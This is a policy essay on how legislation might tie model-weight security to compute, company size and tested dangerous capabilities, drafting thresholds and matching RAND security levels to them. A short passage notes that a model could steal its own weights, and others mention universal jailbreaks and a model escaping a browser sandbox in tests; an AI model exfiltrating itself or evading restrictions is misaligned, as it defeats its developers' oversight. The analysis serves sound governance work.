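A newer proposal would replace compute with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies use it to set voluntary limits on how fast they advance. As a legal trigger, perplexity would have one clear advantage over compute, because it reflects improvements in training methods. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it "directionally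 much better than just compute" for that reason. But perplexity does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the stage in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan also considers it easy to game and expects a limit based on it to push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Models would then gain more of their dangerous abilities after the measurement used to set their required security level.

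### Company size measures the ability to pay

Revenue and spending are the easiest facts for a regulator to obtain, but a regulator can learn little about a model from them. A dangerous model is just as useful to a thief whether its maker earns $10 million or $10 billion a year, and the smaller company is probably easier to steal from. Legislators use size thresholds mainly to spare small firms the expense of compliance, which is a reasonable ground for excusing a start-up from annual reports but a poor one for leaving dangerous weights unprotected.

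Size thresholds are also easy to move in negotiation. To address objections to SB 53, legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The revenue threshold Anthropic suggests has risen too. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave examples of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development, combined with the 10^25 compute test.

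Falling costs also weaken this trigger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of training to a given capability almost eightfold a year. A run that costs $100 million today would cost about $13 million next year and less than $2 million the year after. Many companies far below these size thresholds could afford that.

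### The FRONTIER Act's coverage tests

The FRONTIER Act's July text combines compute with two bands of company size. The bill addresses weight security through a frontier AI framework, which only developers in those bands must write.

| Class of developer | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Must its framework cover weight security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | More than 10^26 | No test | No test | No framework required |
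| Large frontier | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yes |
| Very large frontier | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yes |

The bill makes the bands hard to evade through accounting. It combines a company's figures with those of its affiliates, repeats the calculation every month, and counts AI spending however the company books it.

The bill leaves a gap because a developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, spent $3 billion of it over three years and sold almost nothing. It could train one of the most capable models in the world and still have no duty under the bill to secure the weights. Anthropic's version would cover this laboratory because a developer would need to pass only one of the two tests.

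The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. One argument for allowing increases is that, as chips get cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^26 operations, and some of those models will be ordinary for their time. A fixed threshold would then impose heavy duties on developers far behind the frontier.

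That argument works only if the danger of a given capability falls over time, perhaps because defenses improve. If the danger stays the same, the same amount of compute can produce a more dangerous model every year. The restriction is even odder given the bill's own criteria, which direct the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. An official who followed the criteria and found that dangerous models now needed only 10^25 operations could not lower the threshold to match without a new act of Congress.

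Reviews are required only once every two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall 36-fold between reviews. Anyone adapting the clause should write "increase or decrease" and require a review every year, as Anthropic's framework does. They should also correct the cross-references, because the July text numbers its definitions but the threshold clause refers to them by letter.

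The EU AI Act uses a more flexible trigger. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can amend that threshold as technology changes, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

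### The AI Diffusion Rule tied weight security to compute

The United States once adopted a rule that attached security conditions to model weights based on training compute. The Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It was an export control that mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Models with openly published weights were exempt.

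An exception allowed companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 close allies and partners to hold such weights in most other countries without a license, provided that the weights were stored under specified security conditions. Data center operators that wanted a general authorization to import advanced chips had to meet a longer list of conditions, covering cybersecurity, physical security and staff.

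The rule shows that a law can tie security conditions to a compute trigger, but it has two weaknesses as a template for a domestic statute. The conditions applied only when weights crossed a border, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States did not have to meet them. The rule also had only one compute threshold, so a model trained with 10^28 operations would have had the same conditions as one just above 10^26, even if it was far more dangerous.

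On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and would not enforce it in the meantime, so nobody learned how well the arrangement worked. The department objected to the burden on companies and the effect on relations with other countries, not to the idea of securing weights. It said a formal notice would follow, so it is worth checking the rule's current status before citing it. If the rule had survived unchanged, its threshold would not have covered most of the Claude models of 2026.

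### One level for every frontier model

A legislature could avoid much of this by requiring the same protection for every frontier model. A developer would know the standard before training began and could build one secure facility for all its models. An inspector would check one list. No company would gain from a low test score, and the weights would still be protected if the tests missed a dangerous ability.

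Baselines have drawn political interest, though not specifically for weights. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026), the California governor's office recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment.

The objection to a single level is that it would be wrong for many of the models it covers. SL3 would leave the most dangerous models exposed to theft by leading state agencies, while SL4 would impose its hardware controls on developers whose models had no dangerous abilities. SL5, which RAND judged unachievable in 2024, is not a realistic baseline.

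How much this matters depends on how much frontier models differ from each other, and at any one moment they may not differ much. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so about four months of progress separated the whole group. The scale measures general ability, not skill with pathogens or cyberattacks, but the small gap gives some support to treating the leading companies alike.

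The estimate gives less support to keeping the level fixed, because it also implies that the frontier moves in one year by more than twice the distance between the first model and the tenth. A baseline that suited the models of 2025 would soon be too weak for new ones. If the government raised it for everyone, developers would have to spend more to protect old models whose danger had not changed. A single level also needs a definition of "frontier", and a definition based on compute becomes less reliable over time, just as a compute trigger does.

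### Compute decides who must test, and capability decides the tier

The two-stage design uses a compute threshold and capability tests, each for the task it suits. The threshold first identifies the developers that must test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the test results then determine how much protection the weights need.

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations and a developer plans a training run of 4 × 10^25. The developer must arrange the tests because it plans to exceed the threshold. If the tests show no dangerous capability, the model stays in the lowest tier. If they show that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the model moves to the tier for that capability. A rival's model with the same ability goes in the same tier, even if training it took ten times as much compute.

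The two-stage design makes an inaccurate compute threshold much less harmful. When compute alone fixes the security level, a threshold that is too low forces developers of harmless models to build expensive facilities. With two stages, those developers only have to do a round of testing. A legislature can therefore set the first threshold low and leave some room for gains in efficiency.

The FRONTIER Act includes the first stage and half of the second. It uses tests of compute and size to determine who must assess whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", but it doesn't require a particular level of weight security based on the result.

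The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, combines the same elements differently. Its criteria for a covered company include a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 staff working on AI, and training above 10^26 operations or an adjusted figure set by a commission. It separately requires that the company develop or control systems with frontier capabilities. Drafters should be careful with that structure, because if a law applies only to models already found to be dangerous, a developer can avoid it by not testing. The duty to test therefore has to come first and be triggered by something the developer cannot avoid knowing.

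An efficient developer may train a dangerous model with less compute than the first threshold, so the law needs another way to cover such models. An agency could designate them individually, as the Commission can, or the duty to test could extend to any model that scores close to the current leaders on public benchmarks. Benchmarks can be run only after training, but they are inexpensive and don't depend on the developer's account of its compute.

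The other gap is the period before the test results are in, when the weights exist and nobody knows which tier they belong to. The single baseline is useful here, as a floor for every model that passes the first threshold. A statute could put the whole arrangement in a few sentences:

> A developer that trains, or plans to train, a model using more than 10^25 operations shall test the model for the capabilities in Schedule A and shall protect its weights at no less than the minimum level. If the model has a capability in Schedule A, the developer shall protect its weights at the level that Schedule B assigns to that capability. The agency shall review the threshold of 10^25 operations every year and may raise or lower it.

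## Writing capability thresholds that can be tested

Schedule A is the hardest part of that draft to write because it has to describe dangerous capabilities precisely enough that two competent testers, working separately, would reach the same finding about the same model. Developers' policies are the obvious source of wording, but the companies wrote them for their own use and can reinterpret or replace phrases in a way that a court applying a statute cannot.

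### What a threshold must specify

A usable threshold settles five points:

- the actor, meaning the person or group the model helps
- the harm that this actor could then cause
- the comparison, which is what the same actor could do without the model
- the evidence that counts, including how hard testers must try to bring out the model's ability
- the degree of confidence required, and what follows if the evidence is inconclusive

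It is easy to leave out the comparison with what someone could do without the model. A chemistry student can already learn a good deal about toxic agents from a library, so a model that repeats the same facts adds little. The date of the comparison matters too. If the student without the model may use every other AI model on the market, each new model will seem to add little, even if the whole series has helped novices a great deal. Almost any new model will seem to add a lot if the student may use no AI.

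The actor in a rule about weight security can be someone other than the thief. For example, a criminal group could steal a model and publish it, and a novice could then run it without the developer's filters. Since a thief can also train away the model's refusals, testers should measure a version that does not refuse.

Testable thresholds also need rules on elicitation. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that this had seriously lowered the results. A rule could require such techniques by name.

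### How three developers word their thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds of three leading developers. Anthropic's come from its July 2026 policy, OpenAI's from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The companies revise these documents, so anyone quoting the two older ones should check for a newer version.

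| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Higher: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle without people | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
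| Cyberattack | None | High: automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: develops working zero-days in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automates research, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, or fully automates the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost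 |

OpenAI attaches dates to its comparisons, which makes them easier to test. Google DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds depend on expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on the model. If ten groups a year tried to release a pathogen, and a model raised each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the model would add about one successful attack per decade. If only one group a year tried, it would add about one per century. The model would be the same in both cases, so testers could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold without an intelligence estimate of how many groups would try.

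Cyberattack is in some ways the easiest of the three to test, because evaluators can build a copy of a corporate network and see whether the model breaks in. Phrases such as "reasonably hardened" are difficult to draft, because a statute would have to specify whether the target has current software updates and whether defenders are watching it during the test. Anthropic still has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds this odd but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant one.

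### "Basic technical backgrounds"

Two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) sound plausible but leave much open. One covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The July version keeps this wording.

The policy's example, an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, covers both a software engineer who has never handled a pipette and a biology graduate who spent two summers in a virology laboratory. The engineer might fail even with excellent advice, while the biologist might need very little. "Groups" could mean two friends or an organization of fifty.

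The threshold puts no number on "significantly" and does not define what the actor can use without the model. It also leaves unclear whether the model must help with every step, from obtaining materials to release, or only with the step that usually stops people.

Anthropic's threshold covers weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one. Under California's SB 53, a single incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's test but might not meet Anthropic's.

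Anthropic has since shown that thresholds can be written more precisely. In May 2026 it rewrote its higher threshold, for novel weapons. The threshold now covers well-resourced teams, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs. The model must let such a team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon's potential for harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The model's effect is measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

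The new wording still does not specify what evidence would be enough. In August, Anthropic stopped short of saying that its models could replace those specialists, Webull reported. The new wording could also miss a model that helps a weapons team in some way other than replacing a scarce expert. Mowshowitz considers expert replacement a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that.

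### "Two years of progress in one"

The other February threshold concerned AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed once it determined that a model "could compress" two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

The phrase looks numerical but has no unit. Progress between 2018 and 2024 was uneven, and the policy did not specify whether to use an average year or a fast one, or how to measure progress. It also did not specify how many copies of the model would be running, or on how many chips. The word "could" makes the test hypothetical, because nobody can rerun 2018 to 2024 with a modern model.

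Readers also took "doubling" in two ways. It could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. The difference is large. In an example in the policy, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one:

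9 × 9 = 81

If AI doubles the pace at which methods improve while computing power grows as before, methods become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three, and the combined gain is 3 × 9 = 27. Since log 27 / log 9 = 1.5, overall progress is only one and a half times as fast as usual. Doubling overall progress requires a combined gain of 81. If computing power still grows threefold, methods would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three times their normal pace.

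In July, Anthropic replaced the wording again. It dropped the 2018 to 2024 period and now compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. The new wording also specifies, as the old wording did not, that the threshold is not met if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic concedes in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

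### From a test score to a determination

For biological weapons, evaluators usually start with automated benchmarks, which are cheap and take hours or days. If testers have tried hard to bring out a model's ability and it cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus, it is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the work. A high score is much weaker evidence that it could, because a person may know the right answer and still fail in the lab.

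In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge the result. They can test whether the model gives coherent advice throughout a long project and whether it can diagnose a failed experiment. But an expert will notice a mistake that would ruin a novice's work, and may correct it without thinking. The result also depends on the specialists' judgment, and another panel might reach a different conclusion.

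In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how many in each group succeed. The tasks must be harmless stand-ins for the real ones, so even after a perfect trial, someone must judge how well success at the stand-in predicts success with a weapon.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The research organization Active Site ran such a trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site registered its plan in advance and assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

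| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but people with AI did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

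The result for the whole sequence is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about nine people finished it, four with AI and five without. A standard calculation puts the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it between roughly 0.2 and 2.8, so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. With so few people succeeding, a trial would need around 400 participants in each group to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling, even if the model had no effect.

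The result of an uplift trial also depends on the task. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a much smaller trial in which people only wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with the internet alone. Carrying out a plan is harder than writing a good one, and a threshold that requires "uplift" without naming the task lets a developer choose the harder task for its test.

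### Why the thresholds proved ambiguous

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear enough event to persuade other companies and governments to act. By February 2026, it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that their risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.

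Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A saturated test can't show whether a model has passed the threshold, or by how much. Harder tests take time to build, and stronger models may saturate those as well.

Laboratory trials avoid that problem but are slow. Anthropic supported one and called the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The Active Site trial also lagged behind new models. It tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator could use the result as a lower estimate of what the newer model could do, but not as evidence that it was safe.

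Tests of AI research capability have the same problem with saturation. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, most of Anthropic's relevant tests were already saturated when Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February, so the company based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the original evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, though later evidence persuaded it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

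The July threshold relies less on such tests, because it can be met by a doubling in the pace of progress, but it did not produce agreement either. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

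*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's wider investigation that fall estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range extends above and below the threshold of 2, so it does not settle whether Anthropic crossed it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing independently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders could not check much of this.

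On November 9, Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

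That distinction causes trouble for a rule on weight security, which must specify which weights to protect. A finding about a company's pace of research does not identify any. Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, and the future models did not exist yet. Counting expected progress does give an earlier warning, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test scores show it. A statute that uses such a threshold should therefore specify which weights it covers, for example those of every model the company uses for AI research.

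### Redrafting a threshold as law

The "basic technical backgrounds" threshold is the better candidate for Schedule A, because it describes what a particular model can do. This version covers biological weapons only, since chemical weapons would need different tasks:

> (a) A model has this capability if, on average across the reference tasks, novices who use it are at least twice as likely to complete a task as novices who do not.
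>
> (b) A novice is a person who has no science or engineering degree above a bachelor's and has done less than six months of laboratory work in biology.
>
> (c) The agency shall choose harmless reference tasks that require the main skills needed to produce a biological agent capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
>
> (d) Novices who do not use the model may use the internet and any AI model that was publicly available on December 31, 2023.
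>
> (e) The developer shall test a version of the model that does not refuse, using the tools and prompting methods that a skilled user would choose.
>
> (f) The developer shall treat the model as having this capability unless the evidence shows, with at least 95% confidence, that the model is below the threshold in (a).

The 50-person figure comes from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic also recommends for federal law. The other numbers are choices that a legislature would have to defend.

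The main gain is that people can now disagree about something specific. A developer can plan a trial before it trains the model, and a court can check whether the developer ran it properly. The fixed date in (d) keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. Paragraph (f) settles what happens when the evidence is too weak to prove either low or high risk, as was the case for Anthropic.

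Paragraph (f) also affects which models count as having the capability. In the Active Site trial, the pooled estimate was 1.4 and the range reached 2.62. A rough calculation from those figures gives about a 13% chance that the true increase was more than twofold. A developer could therefore show with 87% confidence, but not 95%, that its model was below the threshold. Under this draft, the models of mid-2025 would count as having the capability, even though the trial found no significant effect. If the law instead required the government to prove a twofold increase, they would not count on the same data.

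Many developers would probably skip the trial and accept the higher tier, because a trial large enough to clear a model could take longer than the model stays competitive. This makes the rule cautious, but it also means that a model's tier depends less on measured danger. A legislature could let the agency accept quicker tests once the agency has shown that they predict the results of trials.

Making the threshold more precise also narrows what the law covers. Results on harmless laboratory tasks are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone obtain restricted materials or release an agent, both of which the original wording included. The draft compares one novice with another, so it could miss a model that is most useful to a team. A ratio is also a poor measure when the task is easy, because a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% meets the test while a rise from 50% to 90% does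 not. Adding "or at least 20 percentage points more likely" to (a) would fix that.

Finally, a threshold written into law is less flexible. Anthropic changed its AI research threshold in April and July 2026 and its novel weapons threshold in May, and a legislature could hardly have moved as quickly. Mowshowitz expects developers to go further and rewrite a threshold, or find a way around it, whenever a model crosses it but seems harmless. That is a good reason to put the threshold in law, but a badly chosen number would then be hard to correct. The statute could therefore fix the actor, the harm and the burden of proof, and leave the reference tasks, the comparison date and the size of the increase to regulations that the agency reviews every year.

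## Matching a security level to each threshold

The law has to specify how well a developer must protect a model's weights once the model crosses a capability threshold. In the two-stage draft above, Schedule B assigns a security level to each capability. RAND left that matching to others, so a drafter can't copy Schedule B from its work. In 2024 RAND wrote only that developers might in future choose security measures according to each model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models not yet assessed.

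Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the same position in RAND's 2026 companion study, calling their scale "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The scale describes what it would take to protect an asset from a particular class of attacker. Whether that protection is worth its cost depends on the asset, the attacker and the future course of AI, and the researchers leave those judgments to others. Legislators have to make them when they write a statute. For each dangerous capability, they must name the strongest attacker that the developer has to stop and accept some risk from anyone stronger.

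### From a capability to a level

A drafter can work from the capability to the level in four steps:

1. Establish what someone could do with a stolen copy that they could not do otherwise.
2. Identify who would want to do that and has the skills, money and chips to use the copy.
3. Identify who could steal the weights and pass them on to those people, whatever the thief's own motive.
4. Find the operational class of the strongest of these attackers, and require the security level with the same number.

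It is easy to skip the third step, and for some capabilities that gives a level that is too low.

### A model that helps novices make known pathogens

Suppose a model meets the redrafted biological threshold. The people most likely to want its help with a known pathogen are lone extremists and small terrorist groups. Few of them are skilled hackers, so most would fall into OC1 or OC2. If they had to steal the weights themselves, SL2 would stop most of them.

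But novices could get the model from someone else who stole it. A criminal group at OC3 could steal the weights for ransom and publish them if the developer refused to pay. It could also sell access to a running copy, which would suit novices because they are unlikely to have the server full of specialized chips that a model of a terabyte or more needs. A disgruntled employee could post the weights online. This model therefore needs SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders.

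The case for SL4 would have to rest on theft by states. Leading states employ their own biologists, so the help a novice needs adds little to what they can do, and they have good reasons to keep the model from terrorists. A state could still lose control of its copy. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry attack used one of them within weeks. But a leak by this route requires a state to steal the weights and then fail to secure them. If a state had a 20% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and one such theft in 20 led to a leak, the risk of a leak by this route would be 1% a year.

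### A model that automates AI research

Now suppose a model can do the work of a whole team of AI researchers. A thief could use it to build stronger models, including ones with other dangerous capabilities. That would take a lot of computing power, both for the model and for the experiments it designs.

Suppose each copy of the model needs eight chips, which rent for $3 an hour each. RAND assumes an OC3 operation can spend at most $1 million, which would run 57 copies for a month and leave nothing for experiments. A state-backed developer with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 copies all year and still have 20,000 chips free. The chip counts and rental price are invented, but the gap between the two attackers would be large under any realistic figures.

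The attackers who matter most here are therefore states and the companies that work with them. Leading intelligence agencies routinely mount OC4 operations, so SL4 is the minimum. The threat alone arguably calls for SL5, because a model that could put a country years ahead in AI is an obvious target for one of the rare OC5 operations. A legislature that settles for SL4 because SL5 may be out of reach should record that reason, so that nobody later assumes that SL4 protects against every attacker.

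Research methods need protection too, because a state with enough chips could steal them instead of the weights and train its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels for methods, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. They list 44 attack vectors, and methods can leak through casual conversations and conference talks as well as hacking. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. For a model that automates AI research, this would let a state get a similar model more easily by stealing the methods.

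A model could also steal its own weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes this among the risks that weight security reduces, but acknowledges that RAND did not design its levels for it. A model that does research on the developer's own network starts with something like an employee's access, so a rule for this threshold should treat it as an insider.

### The same theft by a criminal group and by a state

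| Stolen model | Criminal group at OC3 | Leading state at OC4 or OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps novices make known pathogens | Can publish it or sell access, which puts it within reach of many novices | Gains little that its own biologists can't provide, and has reason to keep its copy secret |
| Automates AI research | Lacks the chips to use it well, but could sell it to someone who has them | Can run thousands of copies to build stronger models |

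The pathogen model is more dangerous in the hands of the criminal group, and the research model is more dangerous in the hands of the state. A rule therefore has to consider who would make a stolen model dangerous as well as how bad the harm would be. The pathogen model could help novices cause a pandemic, which is about as bad as harms get, yet it needs less protection than the research model because the thieves who would make it dangerous are weaker.

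A good reason to require SL4 for models that help develop novel biological weapons, even if SL3 is enough for models that help only with known weapons, is that few specialists can develop novel ones. A state with a modest weapons program may employ none of these specialists, so it would gain a great deal from a model that could replace them.

### What the leading developers recommend

The three developers whose thresholds appear in the previous section have also published at least some of the security levels they pair with them. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy, Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, and OpenAI's 2025 framework and August 2026 announcement.

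| Capability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps less skilled people make known biological or chemical weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft, with no RAND level | SL2+ | Security controls at High, with no RAND level |
| Enables novel biological or chemical weapons | Roughly SL4 | No separate threshold | Critical, with controls not specified in 2025 |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | SL2+ | Controls at High, then stronger weight protection and encryption for possible Critical capability |
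| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | SL2+, exploratory | No security level |
| Speeds up AI research | Roughly SL4 if the pace of progress doubles | SL3 | Security controls at High |
| Fully automates AI research | Roughly SL4 | SL4 | Critical, with controls not specified in 2025 |

SL2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition to the scale. It adds measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and round-the-clock incident response to SL2, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company adopted SL2+ for misuse risks in April 2026, raising its previous standard, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

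Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security levels for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to meet them unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 safeguards for novel weapons, and to pursue ambitious security research projects for automated research. In November, it announced that it had met the automated research threshold. The policy recommends that developers at that threshold have security roughly in line with SL4, but it does not oblige Anthropic to have it.

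OpenAI's position is harder to determine because it is spread over several documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches security controls to High capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, but leaves the response to Critical capability unspecified, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. This gap became a problem in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger weight protection and encryption, and a pause on internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls, but did not name the attackers those controls should stop. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework later that month, so anyone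 quoting the 2025 text should check for a replacement.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53. The framework sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control capabilities into three tiers each, but it has a single list of controls for unreleased weights, including encryption, logging and approval by more than one person. The list is not exhaustive, and none of the listed controls become stricter at higher tiers. California can enforce this framework against OpenAI. It is doubtful whether the state could enforce the company's separate Preparedness Framework, in which security does increase with capability, because OpenAI presents that framework as covering practices that may go beyond the law.

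### Why the recommendations differ

For known pathogens, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagree about the risk from insiders. When Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in 2025, it argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing all of a model's restrictions, than from theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little risk. Google DeepMind considers a leak potentially "highly damaging" because defenses against some of these weapons are so hard to build.

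Anthropic compares how likely a universal jailbreak and a public leak are, but not how long their effects last. Suppose a universal jailbreak appears every other year and the developer patches it after two weeks. The model is then unguarded for an average of one week a year. Now suppose the chance of a public leak is only 2% a year, but the leak matters for two years, until freely available models catch up. That averages about two weeks a year, even though the leak is 25 times less likely than the jailbreak. With different numbers Anthropic could be right, but a drafter should not drop insiders from the rule just because jailbreaks are more common.

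Google DeepMind sets the level below SL3 partly because the people who would gain most from help with a weapon could not mount an OC3 attack. This reasoning also has a gap, because a criminal group that can mount one could steal the weights and sell them to those people. The extra measures in SL2+ address some of this risk, so the difference between SL2+ and SL3 may be small in practice.

The dispute over cyber capabilities is about whether defenders can adapt. State agencies already employ people to find and exploit software flaws, so they could use a stolen model immediately, and the four steps lead to SL4. Google DeepMind agrees that well-resourced states might want such a model but recommends only SL2+. It expects automated defense and other adaptation to limit the damage, and it thinks higher security would reduce innovation too much.

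Defenders can adapt only if they have comparable tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in exploit tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to escape the browser and run commands on the computer. Anyone who stole the model while only OpenAI had it would have had a head start on nearly everyone who needed to fix such flaws. OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), but at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Google DeepMind's argument therefore works better for a capability that defenders have had for a while than for a new one.

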